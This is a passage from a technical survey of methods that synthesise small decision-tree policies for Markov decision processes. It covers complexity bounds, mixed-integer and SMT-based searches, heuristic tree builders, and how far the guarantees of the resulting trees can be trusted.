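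Two competing effects could explain this. A larger limit allows more trees that meet the threshold, so the solver is more likely to find one. But it also adds unknowns, many more trees that miss the threshold and, if the implementation allows them, duplicate numberings. Which effect is stronger probably depends partly on the order of Z3's guesses. Heck and colleagues ran every experiment three times and found the same totals, but the methods are deterministic, so the repeats do not show how sensitive the results are to that order. The gap at 11 nodes for rocks-6-4 might disappear with a different random seed.

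Someone who wants a good tree but not necessarily the smallest one can therefore run several sizes in parallel and take the first success.

### Counting the trees

A simple count shows why the node limit matters so much. Let m = (N − 1)/2 be the number of inner nodes, p the number of different tests available at each of them, and a the number of actions. The number of tree shapes with m inner nodes is the Catalan number

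C(m) = (2m choose m)/(m + 1)

Each inner node has p possible tests and each of the m + 1 leaves has a possible actions, so the number of trees is

C(m) · pᵐ · aᵐ⁺¹

On the 3×3 grid there are four useful tests and four actions, which gives 1 · 4 · 16 = 64 trees with three nodes. They represent the 52 policies counted earlier, because the 16 trees with the same action on both leaves represent only four policies. With 30 tests and four actions, the numbers are:

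| N | Shapes | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 480 |
| 5 | 2 | 115,200 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.5 × 10⁷ |
| 9 | 14 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 11 | 42 | 4.2 × 10¹² |
| 13 | 132 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 15 | 429 | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ |

At one millisecond per tree, a model checker could evaluate all the seven-node trees in under ten hours, but the 15-node trees would take about 19 million years.

The state count does not appear in the formula and affects the number of possible trees only through the number of different tests. A model with six variables of ten values each has a million states but only 54 useful thresholds, while a model with a single variable of 625 values has 625 states and 624 useful thresholds. Reducing the number of tests or actions cuts the number of possible trees by a larger factor when the trees are larger. Halving the number of tests divides the number of seven-node trees by 8 and the number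 of 15-node trees by 128. Halving the number of actions divides them by 16 and 256 respectively.

There are too many possible trees to try each one, but SMPMC's measured running times mostly grew far more slowly than the number of trees. Between N = 5 and N = 15, each additional test multiplies the number of trees in the table by 300 to 390. For refuel-06, the last three proofs each took about five or six times as long as the one before, and for catch-5 the factors were 2.6, 9.7 and 23. The solver evidently excludes large groups of trees at once. For drone-4-2, however, the time rose by a factor of about 600 from one node to three.

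Even the milder growth soon exceeds the 30-minute limit. If a proof takes 80 seconds and each further test multiplies the time by six, the next proof takes eight minutes and the one after that 48. At this rate, a computer ten times faster would allow only one more test, or two more nodes. This extrapolates from a few data points, and other models may behave differently.

### NP-hardness

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that synthesis with a fixed tree template is NP-hard, so almost certainly no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. If a method always solved the problem in polynomial time, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time, which hardly anyone believes.

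The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, a known NP-complete problem. Given a set U of n = 3q elements and a list of triples from U, the question is whether some of the triples cover every element exactly once. For example, if U = {1, …, 6} and the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the first and last triples form an exact cover.

They turn such a puzzle into an MDP with a chain of n + 3 states, starting at state 1 and ending at the goal. In each state, one correct action leads to the next state and every other action leads to a trap. Transitions are deterministic, so a policy reaches the goal with probability 1 if it picks the correct action in every state and with probability 0 otherwise. Because the correct action is different in every state, a successful tree has to send all n + 3 states to different leaves.

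Each yes-or-no test in the tree may check either whether the state belongs to a particular triple or whether it is one particular state. The last three states of the chain belong to no triple. The problem is to decide whether a tree of depth q + 2 can reach the goal.

If there is an exact cover, a decision tree can separate all the states within the depth limit. In the example, the limit is 4. The root tests whether a state is in {1, 2, 3}, and two more tests separate those three states. The other states go on to a test for {4, 5, 6}, where two more tests again separate the three in the set. Two tests then separate the remaining states, 7, 8 and 9.

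Conversely, suppose that a tree of depth q + 2 reaches the goal, and follow the "no" branches from the root to a leaf. At most one state arrives there, so the q + 2 tests on the path must remove all the others through "yes" branches. These include at least two of the three extra states, each of which needs a test of its own. If all three extra states were removed, only q − 1 tests would be left to remove at least 3q − 1 elements of U, and a test removes at most three. So exactly one extra state arrives at the leaf, and the remaining q tests remove all 3q elements. Each of these q tests must therefore test a triple, and no two triples can overlap, so the triples form an exact cover.

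The template can have the shape of the tree described above, which needs only n + 2 inner nodes. A complete template of depth q + 2 would have exponentially many nodes and would take too long to write out for the proof to work.

The argument depends on the depth limit and does not carry over directly to SMPMC, which limits the node count. In this MDP, every successful tree needs at least n + 3 leaves, and a tree that tests for one state after another has exactly that many. The smallest node count is therefore 2n + 5, whether or not an exact cover exists.

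A similar chain does work for node counts, however. Each example in a training set with two labels becomes a state, and only the action that matches its label leads further along the chain. A tree with N nodes reaches the goal if and only if it classifies every example correctly. Finding the smallest such tree is known to be NP-hard, so synthesis with a fixed node count is too.

These proofs concern specially constructed models and do not show where the limit lies for a particular model, or why SMPMC stopped at seven nodes for catch-5 but reached 15 for pacman-6.

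Exponential lower bounds on running time, which are stronger than NP-hardness, often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three literals, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows only as n · log log n / √(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. Any lower bound for decision trees that assumes the hypothesis is now unsupported. NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP is still open, as Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) notes.

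The refutation does not make solvers faster either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method Z3 uses.

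## How good a small tree can be, and how larger trees are obtained

Heck and colleagues tried SMPMC on trees of up to 15 nodes. Whether such a small tree is good enough depends on how much value a policy loses when it is limited to that size. The OMDT experiments give the most direct measurement of this loss because they include depth 3, where a complete tree has 15 nodes. Other methods produce much larger trees but give up some of the guarantees of an exact search.

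### OMDT's mixed-integer program

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer give OMDT's program a linear objective and linear constraints, but some of its unknowns must be whole numbers. The MDP part has an unknown x(s, a) for how often the agent takes action a in state s. Later visits count less, by a discount factor γ per step. With R(s, a) for the expected reward of an action, p₀(s) for the probability of starting in s, and P(s′, a, s) for the probability that a leads from s′ to s, the program is

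maximise the sum of x(s, a) · R(s, a) over all s and a

for every s: Σₐ x(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′, a, s) · x(s′, a) = p₀(s), where the second sum runs over all s′ and a

The constraint requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. On the 3×3 grid with γ = 0.99, a robot that tries to go right from the first cell fails to move with probability 0.1, so its number of visits to that cell, x, satisfies x = 1 + 0.99 · 0.1 · x, which gives about 1.11.

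The remaining constraints force the policy into a tree of fixed shape. Each inner node m selects exactly one test. For every state s, the unknown d(s, m) is 1 if s goes right at m and 0 if it goes left. Each leaf t selects one action, and c(t, a) is 1 if that action is a. The unknown π(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes a in s. For a leaf that one reaches by going left at m₁ and right at m₂ and m₃, the link between tree and policy is

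(1 − d(s, m₁)) + d(s, m₂) + d(s, m₃) + c(t, a) − 3 ≤ π(s, a)

The left side is 1 only if s reaches the leaf and the leaf names a, and it is 0 or less otherwise. Each state has exactly one action, and a last constraint switches off the others:

x(s, a) ≤ π(s, a) / (1 − γ)

No state can have more than 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits, which is 100 for γ = 0.99, so the constraint does not restrict the action the tree chooses.

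A tree with L leaves needs (L + 1) · |S| · (|A| + 1) + 2L − 1 of these constraints, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. At depth 3 this gives 735 for a frozen lake with 16 states and 218,175 for tic-tac-toe with 2,424, matching the totals that Vos and Verwer report. A model with 1.5 million states would need more than 40 million constraints at that depth, even with only two actions.

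To prove that a tree is optimal, the solver first lets the whole-number unknowns take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the value of every tree. It then fixes unknowns step by step until the bound meets the value of the best tree found. The first bound often doesn't help. If every leaf gives each action a share of 1/|A|, the tree constraints allow π(s, a) = 1/|A| everywhere. The visits x can then match those of the best policy of any kind, as long as no state has more than 100/|A| visits. The bound starts to fall only when the solver fixes tests and leaf actions.

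### The cost of stopping at 15 nodes

Vos and Verwer ran OMDT for two hours on each of 13 small problems, with trees limited to depth 3. OMDT found trees close to the unrestricted optimum on eight of the problems. The table gives some of the normalised values, where 0 is the value of the random policy and 1 is the optimum. VIPER, which imitates a given policy, had the same depth limit.

| Problem | States | Actions | OMDT | VIPER | OMDT's tree proved optimal |
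|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Inventory | 101 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| XOR | 200 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.34 | yes |
| Frozen lake 4×4 | 16 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.67 | yes |
| Frozen lake 12×12 | 144 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.19 | no |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.59 | no |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | 5 | 0.52 | −0.10 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 9 | 0.43 | 0.80 | no |

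In the inventory problem, a company chooses among 100 order quantities. A tree with eight leaves can use at most eight of them, but it still matches the optimum. For 3D navigation, dtControl needed 68 inner nodes to copy an optimal policy, but OMDT found an equally good tree with seven.

The solver proved optimality on seven problems, and on all of them the depth limit lowers the normalised value by at most 5%. These seven are not a random sample, because optimality is easier to prove on problems that suit small trees. If a tree of depth 3 is about as good as the best policy of any kind, the first upper bound is already close to the best tree's value. On the other six problems, OMDT's values are only the best it found in two hours. VIPER's tic-tac-toe tree has the same depth and a value of 0.80, so OMDT's 0.43 is the result of an unfinished search and is below what a 15-node tree can achieve.

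The results are similar for larger models. Kinská and colleagues found trees of at most 15 nodes for 15 of their 38 benchmarks when the policy had to be optimal, and for 30 when it could lose up to 0.01 in value. However, their trees can use more complicated tests than thresholds. A single leaf was enough for 18 of the 30, so many standard benchmarks evidently need only a very simple policy.

### Why imitation wastes a small tree

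The frozen lake problems show what goes wrong when a small tree imitates a complex policy. The agent has to cross the ice without falling into a hole, and each move goes in the intended direction or to either side with equal probability. On the 12×12 lake, the optimal policy often visits the right-hand part. VIPER's tree uses leaves to copy that policy's actions there, although an agent following the tree never gets that far. The tree then has too few leaves for the left-hand part, so the agent falls into holes. OMDT's tree uses its leaves for the parts of the lake that its own agent visits.

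A second problem would remain even if every leaf covered states that the agent visits. Suppose two corridors lead to an exit. The short one takes 10 steps but needs a different action in almost every cell, and the long one takes 12 steps with a single turn. At the fork, the values computed for the optimal policy favour the short corridor, because they assume that the agent will keep following that policy. A small tree that copies this choice enters the short corridor and gets stuck. Direct optimisation sends the agent through the long corridor, which takes two more steps.

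More training time does not fix this, because imitation is guaranteed to give an optimal result only if the student can represent everything the teacher does, and a tree with eight leaves usually can't. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) similarly argues that trees that approximate neural networks can be arbitrarily worse than the network, and also large because they copy needless details. It instead rewrites the MDP so that a reinforcement learner's solution corresponds to a tree from the start.

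VIPER's learner fails on XOR for a different reason. The states are points in a plane, and the right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, as in the earlier policy "act 1 if x differs from y". Seven nodes are enough if the first test splits the plane in the right place. But the usual heuristics choose each test by how well it separates the actions on its own, and here no first test separates them at all. The learner therefore picks an almost arbitrary first test and reaches its depth limit before it can correct for it.

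### Exact copies with dtControl

When no depth limit applies, a poor first cut only makes the tree larger. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, presented a tool that turns a memoryless controller into a tree in this way. It scores every available test by the entropy that remains after the split:

H = −Σₐ pₐ · log₂ pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of states on one side of the split that need action a. H is 0 if all of them need the same action and 1 if they are split equally between two actions. The tool picks the test with the lowest entropy, averaged over the two sides, and then splits each side in the same way. The finished tree takes the same action as the given policy in every listed state, so it has the same value, but it may not be small.

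In the experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, dtControl took less than two seconds on each of the 21 models from the comparison with OMDT, and 210 seconds for a policy with 624,000 entries. Removing goal states and states that the policy never reaches from dtControl's input made some trees five to ten times smaller.

dtPAYNT, which is free to choose the policy, often found something smaller. It matched the optimal value with half as many inner nodes on rabin and a sixteenth as many on the inventory problem. For a consensus protocol, its tree was 38 times smaller than dtControl's and had a normalised value of 0.93. On tic-tac-toe and one other model, however, its optimal tree had more inner nodes than dtControl's, because dtPAYNT limits depth and not size.

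On two larger variants, dtPAYNT by itself found no small tree with a reasonable value. These were the consensus protocol with 23,000 states and csma, a protocol for stations that share a communication channel, with 1.5 million states. dtControl's trees for both have depth 19, with 841 inner nodes for consensus and 236 for csma. Both trees are far too large for an exact search to handle as a whole. The problems may not need trees this large, though, because dtControl reproduces whichever optimal policy it is given.

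### Shrinking a large tree piece by piece

Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore used dtPAYNT on parts of these trees. They pick an inner node, freeze everything outside its subtree, and let dtPAYNT search for a smaller replacement. The frozen part already determines the action in every state that does not pass through the chosen node, so the search covers far fewer states. Storm still evaluates the policy of the whole tree, because a run can move between states handled by the subtree and states handled by the frozen part.

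The method started with all subtrees of depth 7 and moved on to depth 6 when none were left. The final policy could lose at most 1% compared with the optimum.

| Model | Time | Subtrees tried | Subtrees replaced | Inner nodes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 1 hour | 54 | 37 | 841 → 452 | 19 → 16 |
| csma | 30 minutes | 34 | 24 | 236 → 22 | 19 → 6 |

Both final trees have a normalised value of 0.99. For csma, more than nine tenths of the original tree was unnecessary at this tolerance, and a person can read the remaining 45 nodes with some patience. The consensus tree still has 905 nodes, including leaves, and like DT-SLIM's trees, it has not been shown to be minimal.

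In a later paper, Andriushchenko and colleagues turned this idea into symbiotic local search. Their tool, dtNESt, builds a tree with dtControl, shrinks subtrees with dtPAYNT, and feeds the result back to both tools. This helps because replacing a subtree usually changes the policy, and dtControl may find a smaller tree for the new policy. They report much smaller trees on models far larger than optimal tree learners can handle.

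Kinská and colleagues, one of whom also worked on dtNESt, found dtNESt to be the strongest competitor to their own tool. dtNESt handled 37 of their 38 benchmarks within 20 minutes, while dtPAYNT on its own solved 15. For a csma model in which the aim is to minimise the expected time until all messages arrive, dtControl 2.0 produced a tree with 125 nodes and dtNESt produced one with 25. These runs required an optimal policy. When Kinská and colleagues allowed some loss of value, dtNESt mostly stopped with internal errors and sometimes returned larger trees.

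### SPOT

*SPOT* keeps OMDT's limit on depth but splits the computation into steps, in the manner of policy iteration. It evaluates the current tree, which gives a value V(s) for every state, and treats these values as fixed. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s once and following the current tree afterwards. SPOT then searches for the tree with the highest score

Σₛ w(s) · Q(s, π(s))

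where w(s) is the weight of state s and π(s) is the new tree's action there. It evaluates the new tree and repeats.

With the values fixed, the action in one state no longer affects the score of another, which makes each step much easier than solving OMDT's full program. SPOT's search branches only on the unknowns of the tree, whereas a standard solver also branches on unknowns for every state. To get an upper bound for a set of trees, SPOT takes each state's highest score under any tree in the set and adds up these scores. No single tree in the set can exceed this total. dtPAYNT's relaxed MDP gives a valid upper bound for the same reason. On a firewire model with 4,093 states, the commercial solver Gurobi took 11,528 seconds for one step, while SPOT's search took 16 seconds on ten processor cores.

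If the search finishes, each step finds the tree with the best score, but this does not have to be the tree with the best value. *SPOT* includes a proof that the method converges to the optimum if trees of the given size can represent an optimal policy and all weights are positive. The proof also assumes that such trees can represent every improved policy along the way, and without this assumption the result fails. Take three states A, B and C, two actions, and a tree with a single leaf:

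| State | stop | go |
|---|---|---|
| A | ends with reward 5 | leads to C |
| B | ends with reward 5 | leads to C |
| C | ends with reward 0 | ends with reward 6 |

Leaving out discounting, "always go" is optimal and earns 6 from every state. Suppose SPOT starts with "always stop", which has the values 5, 5 and 0, and gives all states weight 1, as in the paper's experiments. "Always stop" then scores 5 + 5 + 0 = 10. "Always go" scores only 0 + 0 + 6 = 6, because C still has the value 0 from the old policy. SPOT keeps "always stop". Ordinary policy iteration would first change the action in C alone and then the actions in A and B, but a single leaf cannot represent the policy in between. (The experiments also add random exploration, which may help the search out of such traps but does not restore the guarantee.)

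With an hour per problem and a depth of 3, SPOT's trees had higher values than OMDT's on five of nine models. At depth 4 they had higher values on seven, including a wireless network model where SPOT's tree scored 0.997 and OMDT's 0.377. Starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes sometimes changed the result considerably. It raised SPOT's normalised value from −0.01 to 0.64 for firewire at depth 3, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.65 on the tiger problem.

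Some of the paper's percentage gains can mislead because they are measured against values close to zero. The largest, about 6,500%, is for firewire at depth 4 and compares 0.64 with a value close to zero. Another, of 6,101%, is a rise from 0.0002 to 0.015 on a csma model, which is still very low. On the largest model, a csma variant with 7,958 states, neither method scored above 0.0002. dtPAYNT came within 1% of the optimum on a csma model of almost the same size, but it allowed depths of up to 8 and may have used different rewards. Neither paper compares SPOT with dtPAYNT directly.

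### Trading a bounded loss for size

Kinská and colleagues' tool, dtControl2+ε, takes a tolerance ε from the user and returns a tree whose value differs from the optimum by at most ε. Like dtControl, it builds the tree with a heuristic, so the tree is not guaranteed to be the smallest. Most of the tool's advantage comes from what it does before and after building the tree.

Before building the tree, the tool looks for states where the choice of action hardly matters. It computes the highest and lowest probability of reaching the goal from each state. If the two differ by less than ε, bad choices from that state on cannot lower the probability by more than ε, so the tool drops the state from those the tree must cover. The losses from several dropped states do not add up, because the difference at the first one reached in a run already includes everything that can happen afterwards.

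The tool can also allow several actions in a state, which gives the tree more freedom. It allows an action only if the action has the optimal value and some chance of bringing the agent closer to the goal. The second condition prevents endless loops. Suppose action l leads from s to the goal and from t to s, while r leads from t to the goal and from s to t. In both states, the goal can still be reached with probability 1 after either action, so all four choices have the optimal value. But a tree that takes r in s and l in t keeps the agent moving between the two states forever. If all actions in a state have the same value, the tool also allows a random choice among them, which eventually makes progress.

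After building the tree, the tool tries to prune it. It tests replacements of an inner node and its two leaves with a single leaf, uses Storm to compute each new value, and keeps the replacement that worsens the value least. It repeats this until every further replacement would exceed the tolerance. This takes many Storm runs, so the tool prunes only trees with fewer than 50 nodes. When pruning changed a tree, it removed between 50% and 79% of the nodes on average, depending on the settings.

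Kinská and colleagues illustrate the effect with a robot on a hillside that slides south in 10% of its moves and has to avoid obstacles. The exact tree from dtControl 2.0 has 33 nodes. Their tool needs 21 nodes for an optimal policy and 5 for one that loses at most 0.001. The 5-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. On the csma model for which dtNESt needed 25 nodes, their tool needs 5 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and 3 with a tolerance of 0.01.

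Across the 38 benchmarks, its best trees were more than a hundred times smaller than dtControl 2.0's in 12 cases, and at most half the size of dtNESt's in 23. Each of these is the smallest tree from 12 settings of the tool. They also benefit from the tool's extra tests, which can reduce the node count without making a tree easier to read.

The tolerance is an absolute number, so the user has to choose it to suit the problem. A tolerance of 0.01 allows only a minor loss if the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9. But if the best policy succeeds with probability 0.005, a tree that always fails is within that tolerance, and the pruning step returns a trivial tree.

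### Search without a model

OMDT, dtPAYNT, SPOT and dtControl2+ε all need the complete transition probabilities. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) needs only a simulator that runs a tree from a given starting state and reports the states visited. The simulator must be deterministic, so that one run shows how a tree performs from that state. The user also supplies the starting states, limits on the number of steps and the size of the tree, and a finite list of thresholds for each variable.

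The method goes through all trees within these limits and returns the one that reaches the goal fastest, or the smallest if several are equally fast. With 30 tests and two actions, a single tree shape gives 432,000 trees if it has three inner nodes and 5.6 × 10¹² if it has seven.

The method uses the results of each run to skip trees that would behave identically. Suppose the root tests s₁ ≥ 1 and s₁ never falls below 2.4 during the run. Testing s₁ ≥ 2 instead would have produced the same run, so the method skips that threshold and tries s₁ ≥ 3 next. In a larger tree, skipping one threshold also skips every combination of tests and actions below that node. The method can also stop a run early once it has taken more steps than the best tree so far. Demirović and colleagues report that skipping thresholds can make the search faster by orders of magnitude, though the time still grows exponentially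 with the number of tests and the size of the tree.

The result is optimal only for the listed starting states and thresholds. A pendulum that starts slightly away from a listed state may behave differently, and the search doesn't cover that case. SMPMC and dtPAYNT don't have this gap within their models, because Storm's computation covers every possible run from the initial state.

### Trees with memory

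All the trees so far choose an action from the current state or observation alone. An agent that sees only part of the state may also need memory, which a finite-state controller provides. The controller has a few memory nodes, each with its own table of actions, and further tables that determine the next memory node from the next observation.

*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses dtControl to turn all of these tables into trees. Its example is a mouse in a maze. The mouse sees only the walls around its cell, so several cells look the same. The controller has two memory nodes. In the first, the mouse goes up to the top corridor and then left until it recognises where it is. The controller then switches to the second, which leads the mouse to the target. None of the trees tests whether the mouse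 can go up, so the controller doesn't need that observation. This is hard to see from the tables.

The conversion takes seconds and preserves the controller's behaviour exactly. For switching memory, the tables had 13.5 times as many rows as the trees had nodes on one set of benchmarks, and 5.5 times as many on another. For actions, the ratio was only about 1.7 on both. Like dtControl, the method does not search for a different controller that smaller trees could represent, and the number of memory nodes stays the same.

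These are the inputs, guarantees and largest reported cases of the methods:

| Method | Input needed | Guarantee | Largest case reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMDT | complete model | best tree of the given depth if the run finishes, otherwise an upper bound on its value | 2,424 states at depth 3; optimality proved for up to 533 |
| SPOT | complete model | best score in each finished step, but not the best value overall | 7,958 states at depths 3 and 4 |
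| dtControl | a policy | same action in every listed state; size not minimal | policy with 624,000 entries |
| dtPAYNT on subtrees | complete model and a tree | loss within a chosen limit; size not minimal | 1.5 million states, from 236 to 22 inner nodes |
| Symbiotic local search (dtNESt) | complete model | value checked during the search; size not minimal | benchmarks with up to about 500,000 states |
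| dtControl2+ε | complete model | value within ε of the optimum; size not minimal | benchmarks with up to about 500,000 states |
| Black-box search | deterministic simulator, starting states, list of tests | fastest tree within the limits, for the given starting states only | standard control problems such as the pendulum |
| Trees with memory | a finite-state controller | identical behaviour; number of memory nodes unchanged | memory tables 13.5 times smaller on average |

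## What a synthesised tree does and does not guarantee

A search for a tree of fixed size can end with a tree, a proof that no such tree exists, or a time-out. Anyone with a model checker can verify a tree without trusting the solver that found it. A proof that no such tree exists is much harder to verify, and a time-out does not show whether one exists.

### Rechecking a tree

A fixed tree turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Any probabilistic model checker can then compute the tree's value by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. For a robust tree, this computation must be repeated in every environment. If all the values meet the threshold, the tree is good enough, even if Z3 or the tree encoding had a bug.

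Volk and colleagues show how to do this in Storm, where one call applies a policy to an MDP and returns the induced chain. The chain can also be used to check properties that played no part in the search. They took the policy with the best chance of winning *Orchard* and found a 0.77 probability that the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives. A policy optimised only for picking the cherries first achieves 0.91.

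A second computation in Storm would repeat any error in Storm, so a different tool is better. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) presents a file format for exchanging such models, which Storm, PAYNT and the model checkers PRISM and mcsta can all read and write. But if Storm exports the chain, any mistake it made in building the chain carries over to the other tool. PRISM can avoid this by building the model itself from a description in its own language.

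### Trusting "no such tree"

An impossibility result comes with nothing comparable to test. It covers all trees of the given size, so every part of the system that excludes trees has to be correct:

- The tree formula has to allow every tree of that size.
- Z3 must not lose any solutions during its search.
- Storm's value has to be right whenever it leads to a conflict.
- The code that joins the two has to remove the right actions from the MDP and turn each conflict into the right clause.

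A single wrong conflict can exclude the only good tree. A missed conflict does less harm, because it only prolongs the search or leads to a bad tree that a recheck exposes.

Such errors do occur. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode of one model-checking algorithm has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. It also reports that mcsta's implementation of another algorithm does not converge on some inputs.

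SMPMC's impossibility results have some independent support. In Heck and colleagues' experiments on robust trees, the monolithic baseline, which does not rely on Storm's values, confirmed 19 of SMPMC's 37 proofs that no tree exists and gave no result for the other 18. The two methods never contradicted each other. But both use Z3 and presumably the same tree encoding, so an error in either would affect both methods.

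For very small trees, one can try them all. If a tree for Rocks-6-4 can test only the two coordinates of the 6×6 grid, there are ten useful thresholds and four actions, which gives 10 · 4² = 160 trees with three nodes. A short script could evaluate all of them and confirm that five nodes are the minimum.

A time-out is not evidence that no tree exists, as SMPMC's gaps at 11 and 15 nodes for Rocks-6-4 show. When a dtPAYNT run reaches its limit, one can still recheck the value of the tree it returns.

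### The model, the environments and the tests

Even a correct result holds only for the model, and small errors in the model can change the result greatly. In *Orchard*, each face of the die has probability 1/6. Volk and colleagues replaced this with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best policy wins with probability 0.63 with the fair die, 0.43 with the least favourable probabilities in this range, and 0.80 with the most favourable. A tree that provably wins 60% of games with a fair die could therefore win fewer than 44% with a slightly unfair one.

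A robust tree has a guarantee for each listed environment, but not for the environments in between. Suppose a robot crosses two slippery tiles, and its policy fails only if the robot slips on the first tile but not on the second. If the probability of slipping is p on both tiles, the policy succeeds with probability 1 − p(1 − p). This is 0.91 for p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, but only 0.75 for p = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the policy therefore passes at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 but fails at p = 0.5. Storm can verify a property for a whole range of parameter values at once, so one can use it to check the environments in between once the tree is known.

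An impossibility result also depends on the tests that the tree may use, as the extra tests for *Orchard* showed. It applies only to memoryless policies unless the model itself includes memory. Heck and colleagues add memory by giving the model one copy of every state for each memory state. A seven-node tree might work with one bit of memory even if no seven-node tree works without memory.

### Values close to the threshold

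Heck and colleagues used Storm to compute values to a precision of 10⁻⁴, which is enough unless a value lies very close to the threshold. For example, the optimal policy on the 3×3 grid takes 40/9 = 4.44444… steps. A result 10⁻⁴ too high would wrongly show it missing a threshold of 4.4445, and one 10⁻⁴ too low would wrongly show it meeting a threshold of 4.4444.

A more precise recheck exposes a bad tree that was wrongly accepted. But wrongly rejecting a good policy creates a conflict, which can exclude many policies at once. To demonstrate, Volk and colleagues lowered Storm's precision to 0.1, and the computed best probability of winning *Orchard* fell from 0.63 to 0.58. With a threshold of 0.6, SMPMC could then discard every policy and report that none is good enough.

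A small margin protects against this. If all values are accurate to 10⁻⁴ and the solver proves that no tree reaches 0.899, then no tree reaches 0.9.

The margin helps only if the algorithm achieves its stated precision. Standard value iteration stops when its values barely change, but the result can then be arbitrarily wrong, as Kohlen and colleagues point out. For example, a robot next to the exit that succeeds with probability 0.00001 per attempt and keeps trying will get out with probability 1. Value iteration starts at 0, moves to 0.00001 after one update, and stops there if its threshold for change is 10⁻⁴. Heck and colleagues used optimistic value iteration, which avoids this fault by computing an upper bound as well as a lower one. Floating-point rounding errors can still occasionally turn a yes into a no.

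### Leaves with a random fallback

dtPAYNT's trees can be misleading in another way, because the agent acts at random wherever a leaf names an unavailable action.

If moves into walls are unavailable on the 3×3 grid, a tree with the single leaf "right" still gets the robot to the exit with probability 1, even though the robot has to go up to get there and "up" isn't in the tree. At the right-hand wall, "right" is unavailable, so the robot wanders up, down or left, and after every step left it comes straight back. It reaches the exit after an average of 12 successful moves, or 13.3 steps.

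The same misunderstanding can lead to an incorrect encoding of the tree. If the formula is just a = right, the solver will prove that the robot never goes left, which is false. The formula has to allow every available action in states where "right" is unavailable.

The single-leaf trees for ij-20 and pnueli-zuck-5 work this way. Each names one action, and acting at random is optimal wherever that action is unavailable. Andriushchenko and colleagues discuss the effect on interpretability and note that the available actions are usually known from another source, such as a mask that blocks unavailable ones. This is a reasonable way to keep trees small, but the reader needs the mask as well as the tree.

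One can always replace the random choice in each state with a fixed action without making the value worse. In the grid example, choosing "up" in column 2 reduces the average to the optimal 4.44 steps, but the tree then needs three nodes instead of one.

### Safety needs its own specification

A value threshold does not prevent an agent from entering a forbidden state. Take the original 3×3 grid, forbid the middle cell (1, 1), and ask for a tree that reaches the exit in at most 4.5 steps on average. With three nodes, only two policies meet the threshold, and both happen to avoid the middle. With five nodes, the solver may return this tree:

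- If x = 0, go right.
- If x ≥ 1 and y ≤ 1, go up.
- If x ≥ 1 and y = 2, go right.

The robot goes right, up, up and right. It takes the optimal 4.44 steps and passes through the forbidden cell in every run.

Forbidding every action that could lead into the middle cell would be too strict. It would reject both three-node trees because of the actions they choose in cells that the robot never visits.

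Turning the forbidden cell into a trap that the robot cannot leave works better. A run that never reaches the exit counts as infinitely many steps, so a tree with any chance of entering the trap has an infinite average and misses the threshold. Both three-node trees still take 4.44 steps. The trap works because the value is an expected number of steps. If the value is the probability of success, a threshold of 0.95 still allows a 5% chance of falling into the trap.

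Penalties have a similar weakness. If entering the cell adds ten steps to a run and happens in 1% of runs, the average rises by only 0.1 steps, so the probability of entering a forbidden state needs its own limit. The published version of SMPMC has a single value and a single threshold, but one can compute this probability on the induced chain, reject the tree if it is too high, and continue the search.

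### Certificates

A certificate is a short proof that a simple, separate program can check. With one, a reader could check an impossibility result, just as they can check the tree itself when the search succeeds.

Work on certificates for MDPs is well advanced. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, certify a bound with a list of numbers, one per state. On the 3×3 grid, let x(s) be the number of moves from cell s to the exit, divided by 0.9. To prove that no policy needs fewer steps than x(s), it is enough to check in every cell that

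x(s) ≤ 1 + the smallest expected value of x after one action

In the starting cell, x is 40/9. Going right or up gives 1 + 0.9 · 30/9 + 0.1 · 40/9 = 40/9, and the other two actions give more, so the condition holds. It also holds in the other cells. This proves, without any search, that a threshold of 4 steps cannot be met.

To prove that a policy reaches the exit with at least a certain probability, Chatterjee and colleagues add a second number per state, which shows that the run can always get closer to the goal. The first number alone is not enough, because any value fits a state where the robot is stuck against a wall, as in the monolithic formula.

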